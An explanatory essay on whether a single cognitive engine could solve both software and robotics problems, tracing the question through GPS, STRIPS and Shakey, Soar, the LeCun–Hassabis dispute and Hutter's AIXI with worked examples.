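# Could one general cognitive engine solve problems in both software and robotics?

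## What it means for one engine to solve every problem

The single-engine hypothesis in artificial intelligence holds that one core system could solve problems of every kind, from writing software and proving theorems to running a robot. This core, called the cognitive engine, is the part of the system that decides what to do. It does not include sensors, motors, tools or any fixed controller that turns a command such as "move the hand five centimetres left" into motor currents. People seem to manage with one engine each, since the same person can correct a spreadsheet and load a dishwasher. Researchers have wondered since the 1950s whether a machine could do the same, or whether each kind of work needs its own machinery.

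### Few principles or many

Hope for a single engine usually starts from a view of intelligence. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) stated this view as the hypothesis that a few principles could explain human and animal intelligence, without an "encyclopedic list of heuristics". They compared these principles to the laws of physics, which nobody can use on their own to predict a brain. Similarly, a short list of principles might need a great deal of computation to produce intelligence.

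These principles are inductive biases, preferences that lead a learner to favour one explanation over another that fits the data equally well. Many image-recognition networks, for example, process every patch of a picture in the same way, which builds in the assumption that a cat is the same sort of thing wherever it appears in the picture. Goyal and Bengio proposed further biases for deliberate thought, including the assumptions that knowledge about abstract variables applies to many instances and that changes in circumstances usually come from a few causes. Nothing on their list is specific to software or robotics, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants one engine for both.

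Almost two decades earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and the search for one simple process behind it "physics envy". He pictured the mind as a system of interdependent parts, like the organs of a body. The heart, for example, supplies oxygen for everything a person does, and a person without one dies. He also distinguished generic methods from general systems, which can cope with problems of every kind. Given enough computing power, engineers could train a neural network on any problem where small improvements lead towards a solution, but he considered such a network generic, not general.

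Much of his case rested on the failures of AI's first fifty years, and that part is weaker now that fairly simple training procedures have produced the large networks of the 2020s. He could still answer that the complexity has only moved into what the networks learn. His view is also more compatible with a single engine than it first looks, because one engine need not rest on a few principles. Many of his subsystems serve internal functions, such as forming concepts, and an engine with a hundred indispensable parts might use all of them both when working on a program and when handling a cup.

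### Four strengths of the claim

"One engine" can itself mean several things. Most current systems are neural networks, whose weights are the numbers that training sets. The architecture is the arrangement those numbers sit in, and the learning rule is the procedure that adjusts them. With these terms the claim comes in four strengths, from weakest to strongest:

1. *Shared principles.* The same general ideas, such as searching for steps towards a goal, account for success in software and in robotics. The two systems may have no component in common.
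2. *Shared design.* One architecture and one learning rule suffice for both, though engineers may train a separate network for each.
3. *Shared weights.* One trained network does both jobs, perhaps with an extra learned part for the robot.
4. *Shared weights, with nothing learned for the body.* The network that repairs software also runs the robot, through fixed controllers and ordinary software alone.

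Each claim more or less implies the weaker ones, but none implies the next stronger one. If a laboratory trains one network on programs and a second network of identical design on recordings of a robot arm, and both do well, that supports shared design. It is no evidence for shared weights, since the weights in the two networks may all differ.

Now suppose the laboratory trains one large network on both software and robotics data, then adds a smaller network that converts its output into movements. The small network has been trained at length on that particular arm. Both tasks use the large network's weights, but the small network may be doing the difficult part of controlling the arm. To find out, the laboratory would have to replace the large network with an untrained one and measure how much performance drops.

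Even a single network with no additions might not be one general engine, because it could contain two separate specialists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that some large models send different inputs to different subsets of their weights, and interprets this design as an acknowledgment that uniform sharing has limits. We can test whether the skills are connected by measuring transfer, which is whether training on one task improves performance on the other. If extensive training on code doesn't improve the robot's movement at all, the two skills share little beyond being stored in the same network.

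### A program and a cup

Two tasks illustrate the comparison: an agent has to repair a program that fails its tests, and a robot has to pick up a cup from a counter and put it in a dishwasher. The robot's task resembles an example that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used to show how far machines lag behind people. LeCun (2024) said in a lecture that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one shot.

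The same notation describes both. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ in pursuit of a goal $g$. The rule or network that picks the action is its policy:

$$a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t, g)$$

For the program, the observations are source files, error messages and test results. The actions are opening a file, changing a line and running the tests, and the goal is for every test to pass. A language model handles all of this as tokens, the units in the sequence it reads or writes. A token usually stands for a piece of text, but it can also stand for part of an image or a movement, so the same sequence can include robot control.

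For the cup, the observations are camera images and joint angles, perhaps with force readings from the end effector, the gripper or hand at the end of the arm. The actions are new target positions for the joints and a wider or narrower grip. The goal is to have the cup upside down in the rack, unbroken. These actions make sense only for one embodiment, the body that the policy controls. Joint angles that set the cup down with one arm would drive a longer arm into the rack.

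The shared notation hides a good deal:

| | Repairing the program | Putting away the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The agent can undo an edit or restore a saved copy at almost no cost | A dropped cup stays broken |
| Time pressure | The files stay as they are while the engine works | The cup can slip between one decision and the next |
| Noise | The same test on the same code nearly always gives the same result | Glare hides edges, and the same command ends in slightly different places |
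| Contact forces | None | A loose grip drops the cup, a tight one may crack it, and the rack pushes back |
| Available data | Public archives hold vast amounts of code, often with its edits and tests | Somebody has to record robots at work or build a simulation |

Time pressure is the easiest of these to quantify. An engine that takes two seconds for each decision is barely hindered when working on the program. But an arm with a control rate of 50 hertz (50 commands per second) needs a hundred commands in that time, so the engine must either be faster or issue coarse instructions and leave another component to fill in the rest. The system can still support the strongest of the four claims if that component is a fixed controller, but not if it is a second trained network.

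Some rows separate software from robotics less cleanly than the table suggests. A software agent can't undo deleting a live database either, and some software tests fail at random. But contact forces have no real counterpart in code, and data is much scarcer for robots. Roboticists have long found everyday movement harder to automate than chess, an observation they call Moravec's paradox.

### Why universal computers do not settle it

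Given enough time and memory, a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, can run any program, and so can an ordinary laptop. But that alone doesn't show that one engine could solve problems in both software and robotics.

However, universality is a property of the machine that runs the programs. A laptop can run both a code-repair system and a dishwasher controller, and the two may have nothing in common except the chip. Universality therefore doesn't establish any of the four claims, not even the claim of shared principles. It also doesn't help anyone find the right program. Yudkowsky compared it to knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms, which doesn't help a builder decide where to put them.

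Learning raises a further obstacle, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a task has eight possible inputs, each with the correct answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers for five. Three inputs remain, so $2^3 = 8$ rules agree with everything it has seen. For each remaining input, four of those rules give yes and four give no. If all rules are equally likely, every learner will be right half the time on those inputs, on average. A learner can beat chance only by favouring some rules over others, and it does worse where the favoured rules are wrong. Goyal and Bengio conclude that no completely general-purpose learning algorithm exists.

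That rules out an engine for every possible problem. It is a much weaker objection to an engine that can both repair code and handle crockery, because some rules are more common than others in the real world. Goyal and Bengio also explain that a learner that has encountered tasks A, B and C can do well on a new task D if the tasks share some structure. The theorem doesn't establish whether repairing code and handling crockery share enough structure, so that has to be tested by experiment.

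Time and cost also matter. With ten options at each step and twenty steps to the goal, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Solving any problem in principle is therefore very different from solving a wide range of problems at a usable speed and cost. AIXI, a single equation for an agent in every computable environment, is an example of the first. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, call a totally general system "a fiction" for anything with finite resources, though perhaps a useful one for mathematicians. They expect a real engine to combine general principles with structures suited to the tasks it developed on, and they note that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen.

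### LeCun against Hassabis

The two senses of "general" were at the center of a public dispute in December 2025. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, rejected the concept of general intelligence in *EP20* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck dated 15 December. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people only think of themselves as general, and gave chess as an example, which they play badly compared with computers because their brains lack the speed and memory to search through the possible moves.

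Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it learns, but argued that in principle the architecture of a general system "is capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory ...". He wrote that human brains and AI foundation models (large networks with very broad training) are both approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

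LeCun answered him in February in a paper with Goldfeder and two others. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

On finite systems, the two men agree more than their tone suggests. A month later at Davos, both also said that current language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Neither man's main argument helps much in deciding whether one engine could solve problems in both software and robotics. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines faces the objection illustrated by the laptop with two windows. LeCun's sliver doesn't help either, because fixing a program and putting away a cup both lie inside it, as people can do both.

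Goldfeder and colleagues' more relevant argument is about engineering. Tasks that compete for a network's capacity can worsen its performance on each of them, which is called negative transfer, and with limited resources a specialist should beat a generalist at the specialist's own job. They argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This is a reasonable prediction about which system will be *best* at each task, but a single engine could be worse than the specialists at both jobs and still be good enough at both to be worth having. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and that a single system might match the specialists if it developed specialised internal parts.

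### Realists and pluralists

Some of the disagreement is older than any of these systems, and data may not settle it. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) place researchers on a spectrum between two positions. An intelligence realist believes that a single universal process makes up intelligence wherever it occurs, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. A pluralist believes that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that there is no common scale for ranking them.

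Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across bare ground by tracking the distance and direction it has walked. This method would fail badly in a forest, where an animal does better with landmarks. A realist replies that ants and people solve the same problem, efficient travel under uncertainty, in different ways. The pluralist answers that this shared problem exists only in an outside observer's description of two unlike animals.

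That objection applies to the formula for a policy given above. The formula fits the program and the cup equally well, but it would also fit a thermostat, so it is no evidence that the two tasks call on the same ability. Realists need stronger evidence, and transfer is the obvious candidate. If practice at repairing programs made a robot better with cups, it would be hard to maintain that the tasks share only an observer's notation.

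A determined pluralist could still attribute a modest gain to overlap in the training data, and a realist could blame a failure on too little training. Oldenburg and colleagues find this pattern across AI research, where realists see improving performance as progress towards general intelligence and pluralists see the same improvement as better scores on particular tests. They also describe positions in between, such as believing that intelligence is one process but testing each skill separately because no universal measure is yet practical.

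## The General Problem Solver and the robot Shakey

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early attempt to turn one universal process into a working program. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed it in the late 1950s. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of it. They kept the methods for solving problems separate from the descriptions of particular problems, so a user could give GPS a new kind of task by writing a new description, without changing the methods. Newell and Simon also meant the program as a theory of human thought, and they compared its steps with what students said aloud while working on the same exercises.

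### Means-ends analysis

A problem for GPS consists of *states*, which are possible situations, and *operators*, which are steps that turn one state into another. The program must find a sequence of operators that leads from a starting state to a goal. Trying every sequence would take too long, so GPS relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes this kind of search as choosing a step tentatively, anticipating its outcome, and backing up if the outcome looks bad.

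GPS's main heuristic was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks in a table for operators that reduce differences of that kind. If the operator can't be applied in the current state, GPS adopts the subgoal of reaching a state where it can. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes a subgoal, and telephoning the repair shop becomes a subgoal of that.

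GPS did many of its early exercises in symbolic logic. In one of them it had to turn the expression on the left into the one on the right:

$$R \land (\neg P \rightarrow Q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (Q \lor P) \land R$$

Here $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", $\neg$ means "not" and the small arrow means "if ... then". Two operators are enough. The first swaps the two sides of an "and" or "or", and the table pairs it with differences in order. The second replaces "if A then B" with "not-A or B", and the table pairs it with differences in the connective, the word that joins two parts.

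1. R is on the left in the starting expression and on the right in the goal. This is a difference in order, so GPS swaps the sides and gets $(\neg P \rightarrow Q) \land R$.
2. R now matches, but the other part has an "if ... then" where the goal has an "or". GPS applies the replacement. Since not-not-P is the same as P, the result is $(P \lor Q) \land R$.
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them and reaches the goal.

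The procedure itself contains nothing about logic. With other operators and another table, the same comparison could guide the moving of boxes between rooms.

### Eleven kinds of task

George Ernst tested how far this generality went in his 1966 doctoral thesis, which he and Newell revised as the book *GPS* (1969). They gave the program eleven kinds of task. GPS proved a theorem, integrated simple expressions, parsed a sentence and continued a series of letters. It also solved several puzzles, including one about a monkey that must push a box under some bananas to reach them.

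The Tower of Hanoi suited GPS best. In this puzzle the player moves rings of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. Ernst and Newell ranked the differences by ring size, so GPS always dealt with the largest misplaced ring first and made no wrong moves.

GPS also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. This puzzle is more awkward for means-ends analysis, which favours steps that reduce the difference from the goal, because halfway through the solution two people have to row back together, which increases that difference.

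The task GPS could not solve was the bridges of Königsberg, where the aim is to cross each of the town's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. GPS could search for a route and fail, but it couldn't show that there was none. Euler counted the bridges at each piece of land. All four pieces have an odd number, but a walk that crosses every bridge once allows at most two such pieces, its start and its end. GPS could not have found this argument by extending routes. It would have had to describe the problem differently, and it had no operator for that.

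GPS was also weaker than specialised programs. The integrals it solved were elementary, whereas SAINT, which James Slagle had written in 1961 for integration alone, solved 84 of 86 problems, many of them from university examinations. GPS's success was also partly due to Ernst and Newell, who supplied the operators for each task and chose and ranked the differences. Ranking the Tower of Hanoi's rings by size, for example, removed most of the difficulty before the program started.

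Ohlsson concludes that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed. But he still considers heuristic search, their theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems, the centrepiece of the subject, though "seriously incomplete". This gives some support to shared principles, the weakest of the four claims, but doesn't establish that one strategy works well everywhere.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

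Newell and Simon later made a broader claim that didn't depend on GPS. In their Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols combined into expressions and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, such as charges in a computer's memory.

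An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. In a robot's memory, for example, "box 3" designates a particular box if the robot can use the expression to find and push that box. The system can also *interpret* some expressions, which means carrying out the processes they designate, as a computer does when it runs a program.

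They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "General intelligent action" meant action with the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity. That scope includes both repairing a program and putting away a cup.

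Newell and Simon denied that there is any "intelligence principle" and treated symbols as one structural requirement for intelligence among others. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which gives doctors a kind of cause to look for but doesn't identify the germ or guarantee that there is one.

They argued for sufficiency empirically, pointing to two decades of programs that played games, proved theorems and solved puzzles. They also cited work in psychology in which programs of this kind reproduced the steps people took, as evidence for necessity. They added that nobody had proposed an equally specific alternative.

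The evidence did not fully support the claim of sufficiency, because every one of those programs was narrow. The hypothesis had no rival in 1976, but large neural networks have since become one. Most of what a network has learned is in its weights, which nobody can read as a set of expressions. A defender could reply that these networks run on ordinary computers, which fit the definition. But that reply reduces the hypothesis to little more than the claim that computers are universal, and Newell and Simon insisted that they were saying something more specific about how an intelligent machine is built.

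### Shakey and STRIPS

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on a mobile robot called Shakey. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes a robot with wheels and a camera that could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. The project offers an early test of whether the method behind GPS could control a physical robot.

Shakey's planner, STRIPS, combined the GPS approach, which Richard Fikes had learned at Carnegie Mellon before coming to SRI, with theorem proving, which Nils Nilsson's group had been working on. Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971) describes how the program uses means-ends analysis to choose operators and theorem proving to work out what is true in a given state. Representing the state as a list of logical statements, called the world model, allowed much more complex states than GPS could handle.

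A STRIPS operator has three parts: preconditions that must be true before the step, deletions that the step makes false, and additions that it makes true. Two operators are enough for a small example in the style of Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), where X and Y stand for any two rooms:

| | Go through a door | Push a box through a door |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Robot in X; a door joins X and Y | Robot in X; box in X; a door joins X and Y |
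| Deletions | Robot in X | Robot in X; box in X |
| Additions | Robot in Y | Robot in Y; box in Y |

Suppose the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door joins the rooms. The goal is to have the box in room 1.

1. The goal doesn't follow from the world model, so STRIPS looks for an operator whose additions would supply it. Pushing the box from room 2 to room 1 would do so.
2. STRIPS checks the preconditions for the push. The box is in room 2 and there is a door, but the robot is in the wrong room. Having the robot in room 2 becomes a subgoal.
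3. Going through the door would achieve the subgoal, and its preconditions are already true. STRIPS applies it to the model, deleting "robot in room 1" and adding "robot in room 2".
4. The push now fits. STRIPS deletes the old positions of the robot and the box and adds the new ones, which include "box in room 1".

The plan is to go through the door and push the box back. Nothing has moved yet, because STRIPS has only edited its list of statements. Fikes and colleagues also had the system generalise finished plans by replacing the particular rooms and boxes with variables, and store the results as new operators. A later plan could use the whole sequence as a single step, so Shakey could apply some of its experience from one errand to another.

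### What was general and what people wrote by hand

Shakey used several layers of software to carry out a plan. Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics* explains that a program called PLANEX accepted goals, called STRIPS for a plan and supervised its execution. PLANEX tracked the state of the world and compared it with the preconditions of the coming steps. Intermediate-level actions, such as driving across a room, formed the layer below PLANEX and called low-level actions that controlled the wheels and the camera.

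The driving routine found its path with A\*, an algorithm that Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had published at SRI in 1968. For each place $n$ that the robot might go through, A\* calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ estimates the cost from there to the destination. The algorithm always extends the path with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the path it returns is the cheapest one. Programmers have since used A\* to find routes on maps and in video games, so a method developed for a robot turned out to be useful in ordinary software.

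STRIPS, A\* and the basic scheme of PLANEX were general. Researchers wrote nearly everything else specifically for Shakey and its rooms, including the operators, the driving and pushing routines, and the programs that interpreted camera images. They also made the rooms easier to interpret from those images by using large, plain objects and dark baseboards that marked the edge of the floor. A robot with an arm could have used STRIPS, but it would have needed new operators and new lower layers.

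The planner was so independent of the body that it could plan actions Shakey was unable to perform. In one test, STRIPS produced a plan to push a box to a light switch, climb onto the box and turn on the light. The real robot could not climb a box or work a switch. This is good evidence both that one search method can serve symbolic and physical tasks and that such a method contributes little to physical skill.

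Shakey had roughly the layout described in the strongest of the four claims, with a general engine on top of fixed controllers. But that claim is about a trained network, and Shakey's engine had no weights and had learned almost nothing. Its programmers supplied its knowledge of boxes and doors.

### Why the method stalled

One obstacle was the exponential growth of search. Heuristics that leave three options at each step instead of ten would cut the 20-step search described earlier from more than 3,000 years to 3.5 seconds, but a 40-step search would still take about 385 years. Heuristics slow the growth, but it remains exponential. In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon themselves gave the example of a theorem prover that had failed to overcome it.

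In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. But many real problems are much easier. Earl Sacerdoti's planner at SRI settled the most important preconditions first and filled in details such as closed doors later. Modern planners can find plans with hundreds of steps when the subgoals don't interfere much with each other.

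People also had to supply the representation, and a good one can make a problem much easier to solve. In missionaries and cannibals, a program that tracks the six people and the boat individually has $2^7 = 128$ arrangements to consider. If it only counts the missionaries and cannibals on one bank and notes where the boat is, it has $4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$. Amarel, an AI researcher writing in the 1960s, reformulated the puzzle five times, making it easier to solve each time. He discussed whether a machine could make such changes, but he had made these himself. Newell and Simon recognised this limitation, and Ohlsson reports that in the early 1970s they suggested that researchers focus on where problem spaces and search strategies come from.

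The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 while trying to represent actions in pure logic. If a robot pushes a box, logic alone doesn't guarantee that the walls keep their colour or that the other boxes stay where they are. Somebody has to write a statement for each action and each fact it doesn't affect. With 20 actions and 50 kinds of fact, that could require up to 1,000 statements.

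STRIPS avoids this by assuming that every statement stays true unless the operator deletes it. That works well if the lists of deletions and additions are complete, but in a physical room they rarely are. If a cup is on the box, pushing the box moves the cup too. Lecture slides from Michigan Tech give the example of picking up a block, which also moves its shadow and reduces the weight on the table. Accounting for such side effects is the closely related ramification problem. Engineers can write rules to derive some side effects from others, but they still have to think of the relevant ones.

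Logicians have since found compact ways to state what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett were more interested in the broader problem of how a system can tell which of its beliefs an event affects without checking them all. This is often less serious for a software agent, which can reread the files or rerun the tests and get an exact answer. A robot can also look again, but its camera may miss an object. Shakey also had little ability to respond to new situations while driving from place to place. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks rejected the whole design and built robots without a central world model.

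### Soar and the Common Model of Cognition

Newell thought the remedy was a more complete engine. In his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he argued that psychologists had accumulated many small theories and should try to explain a wide range of behaviour with one cognitive architecture, the fixed machinery that stores and uses knowledge. His main example was Soar, an architecture he had begun to develop with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Laird and Rosenbloom's retrospective on Newell, describes his whole career as the pursuit of one question, the nature of the mind.

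Soar stores its skills as if-then rules and keeps a description of the current situation in a working memory. In each cycle, some rules propose operators, others compare them, and Soar selects one and applies it. If the rules don't settle on an operator, Soar reaches an *impasse* and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Soar works on the subgoal with the same cycle, perhaps by trying the options on an internal model. When it succeeds, a process called chunking stores the result as a new rule, so Soar can act without searching the next time a similar situation comes up.

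Soar's learning process, chunking, improved on GPS, which had to search again each time. Some learned rules, though, take so long to match against working memory that they slow the system down. Researchers used Soar to design simple algorithms, configure computer systems and arrange blocks with a robot arm. The same architecture and learning process served both software and robotics, which supports the claim of shared design on a small scale. But each project had its own rules, and nobody showed that experience with blocks improved the design of algorithms.

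In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere proposed what is now called the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what Soar and other leading architectures had in common. The model has a working memory at the centre, connected to perception, motor control, a memory for skills and a memory for facts. One cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, so the central system makes at most 20 decisions a second. That is too slow for an arm that runs at 50 hertz, so the motor component has to fill in the movement between decisions.

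Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. It predicted the communication between brain regions better than six alternative arrangements. If the result holds up, it suggests that people use the same overall arrangement for very different tasks. The result doesn't show how much knowledge the tasks share, or that a machine with the same arrangement would be equally versatile.

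The most direct answer to the problem of representation came from Rosie, a Soar agent that Laird's group at the University of Michigan built to learn new tasks from instruction. It could control a tabletop arm that moved blocks. A teacher explained a puzzle in simple English, describing the legal moves, the goal and any situations to avoid. Rosie connected the words to objects it could perceive, asked about anything it didn't understand, and built its own representation of the problem. It then searched for a solution much as GPS had.

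James Kirk and Laird reported in 2019 that Rosie had learned the concepts for 40 games and puzzles in this way, each from a single round of instruction. It could also reuse a concept from one game in another. A person still supplied the essential description, but in ordinary sentences instead of code. Later researchers would use language models to supply much of the planning knowledge for robots. Rosie's programmers had still written its basic perception and arm movements by hand. Its puzzles also had much in common, including blocks, positions and legal moves, so reusing a concept among them was a much smaller step than carrying one over from software to robotics.

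## AIXI, a single equation for every environment

People had to describe each new kind of task to GPS, STRIPS and Soar before the programs could work on it. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need no such description. It begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, considers every explanation that a computer program could express, gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter wrote the whole agent as one equation, which no computer can evaluate exactly. AIXI is therefore a theoretical limit, and the theorems about it may or may not carry over to machines that people can build.

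### Rewards and weighted programs

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The reward replaces the goal $g$ in the earlier formula for a policy. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a machine may not understand instructions, and animal trainers use treats for the same reason.

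In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. A good player who kept seeing two heads would suspect biased coins and switch to "two". The same scheme can cover the program and the cup, with a reward of 1 for the program when every test passes and for the cup when it is in the rack, unbroken.

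The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many explanations usually fit what it has seen. For instance, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

Ray Solomonoff expressed this preference mathematically in 1964. In his scheme, every program that reproduces the observations so far is a possible explanation. A program of $\ell$ bits has the weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. A new observation rules out the programs that contradict it, and the rest keep their relative weights.

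### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of AIXI as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $k$ is the current cycle, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and the subscript gives the cycle.
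- $q$ is a program that might describe the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is the reference machine, a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards.
- $\sum$ adds up all the possibilities written below it.
- $\max$ selects the largest total that any action can achieve, and $\arg\max$ returns the action that achieves it.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced the agent's actual past followed by one imagined future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from the end of the agent's life to the present, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each step.

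Suppose an agent has two levers and has only ever pulled the left one, which pays 0.5 each time. Only two programs fit its experience. In the 3-bit program the right lever pays nothing, and in the 5-bit program it pays 1. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent considers the shorter program four times as likely, which means 80% against 20%. If it has $n$ pulls left and stays with the left lever, it earns $0.5n$. If it tries the right lever once and then uses whichever is better, it earns on average

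$$0.2 \times n + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(n-1) = 0.6n - 0.4$$

With two pulls left, trying the right lever earns 0.8 on average and staying earns 1, so AIXI stays. With ten pulls left, trying the right lever earns 5.6 on average and staying earns 5, so AIXI tries it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, points out that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It explores when the information is likely to earn it more reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

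### A terminal and a robot arm

The equation requires only a finite list of possible actions and a finite list of possible observations and rewards. It doesn't specify whether an action is a keystroke or a movement, so action 17 could mean "run the tests" on a terminal or "turn the elbow by one degree" on a robot arm. An engineer who moved AIXI from the terminal to the arm would replace the two lists and keep the same equation.

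Hutter imagined connecting AIXI to ASIMO, a humanoid robot built by Honda. AIXI's observations would come from the robot's camera, microphone and other sensors, and its actions would drive the robot's loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. The reward would combine the robot's battery level and physical condition with praise or punishment from a teacher. AIXI would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and Hutter expected that without a teacher the robot would run out of battery.

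The equation treats software and robotics alike partly because it omits some of what makes robotics difficult. It assumes that the environment doesn't change until the agent finishes its turn, however long that takes, but a real cup keeps slipping while a robot computes. AIXI is also not part of the world it acts on, because no program can compute AIXI and so none of the programs it considers can contain it. A real robot's computer is part of the world, and the robot can damage it by dropping it or spilling water on it. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory in which the agent can reason about itself and about other agents like it.

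### A score for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a score for any agent. Their informal definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

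A toy version with three environments shows how the score works. The bit counts and rewards are invented, and real chess would take far more than 12 bits. The chess program plays chess perfectly but does very poorly elsewhere. The simple learner only tracks which recent actions led to rewards.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
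| Keep pressing the same button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Play chess | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 0 |

$$\Upsilon(\text{chess program}) = \frac{0.1}{8} + \frac{0.1}{32} + \frac{1}{4096} \approx 0.016$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{simple learner}) = \frac{0.9}{8} + \frac{0.8}{32} + 0 \approx 0.138$$

The simple learner scores more than eight times as high. Legg and Hutter wanted this result, and they argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it could only play chess.

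However, very simple environments dominate the score. If the shortest description of a kitchen took 1,000 bits, perfect dishwashing would add at most $2^{-1000}$, a decimal with 301 zeros before the first nonzero digit. An agent could score almost as high as possible and still fail at both the program and the cup. Using the score also means assuming that rewards from unlike environments belong on one scale. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore cite both the score and AIXI as examples of intelligence realism. A pluralist would reject adding these rewards together at all.

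### What the theorems establish

AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure. Genewein and colleagues explain that it is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. The top score is less impressive than it sounds because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI, which maximises the same average that the measure calculates.

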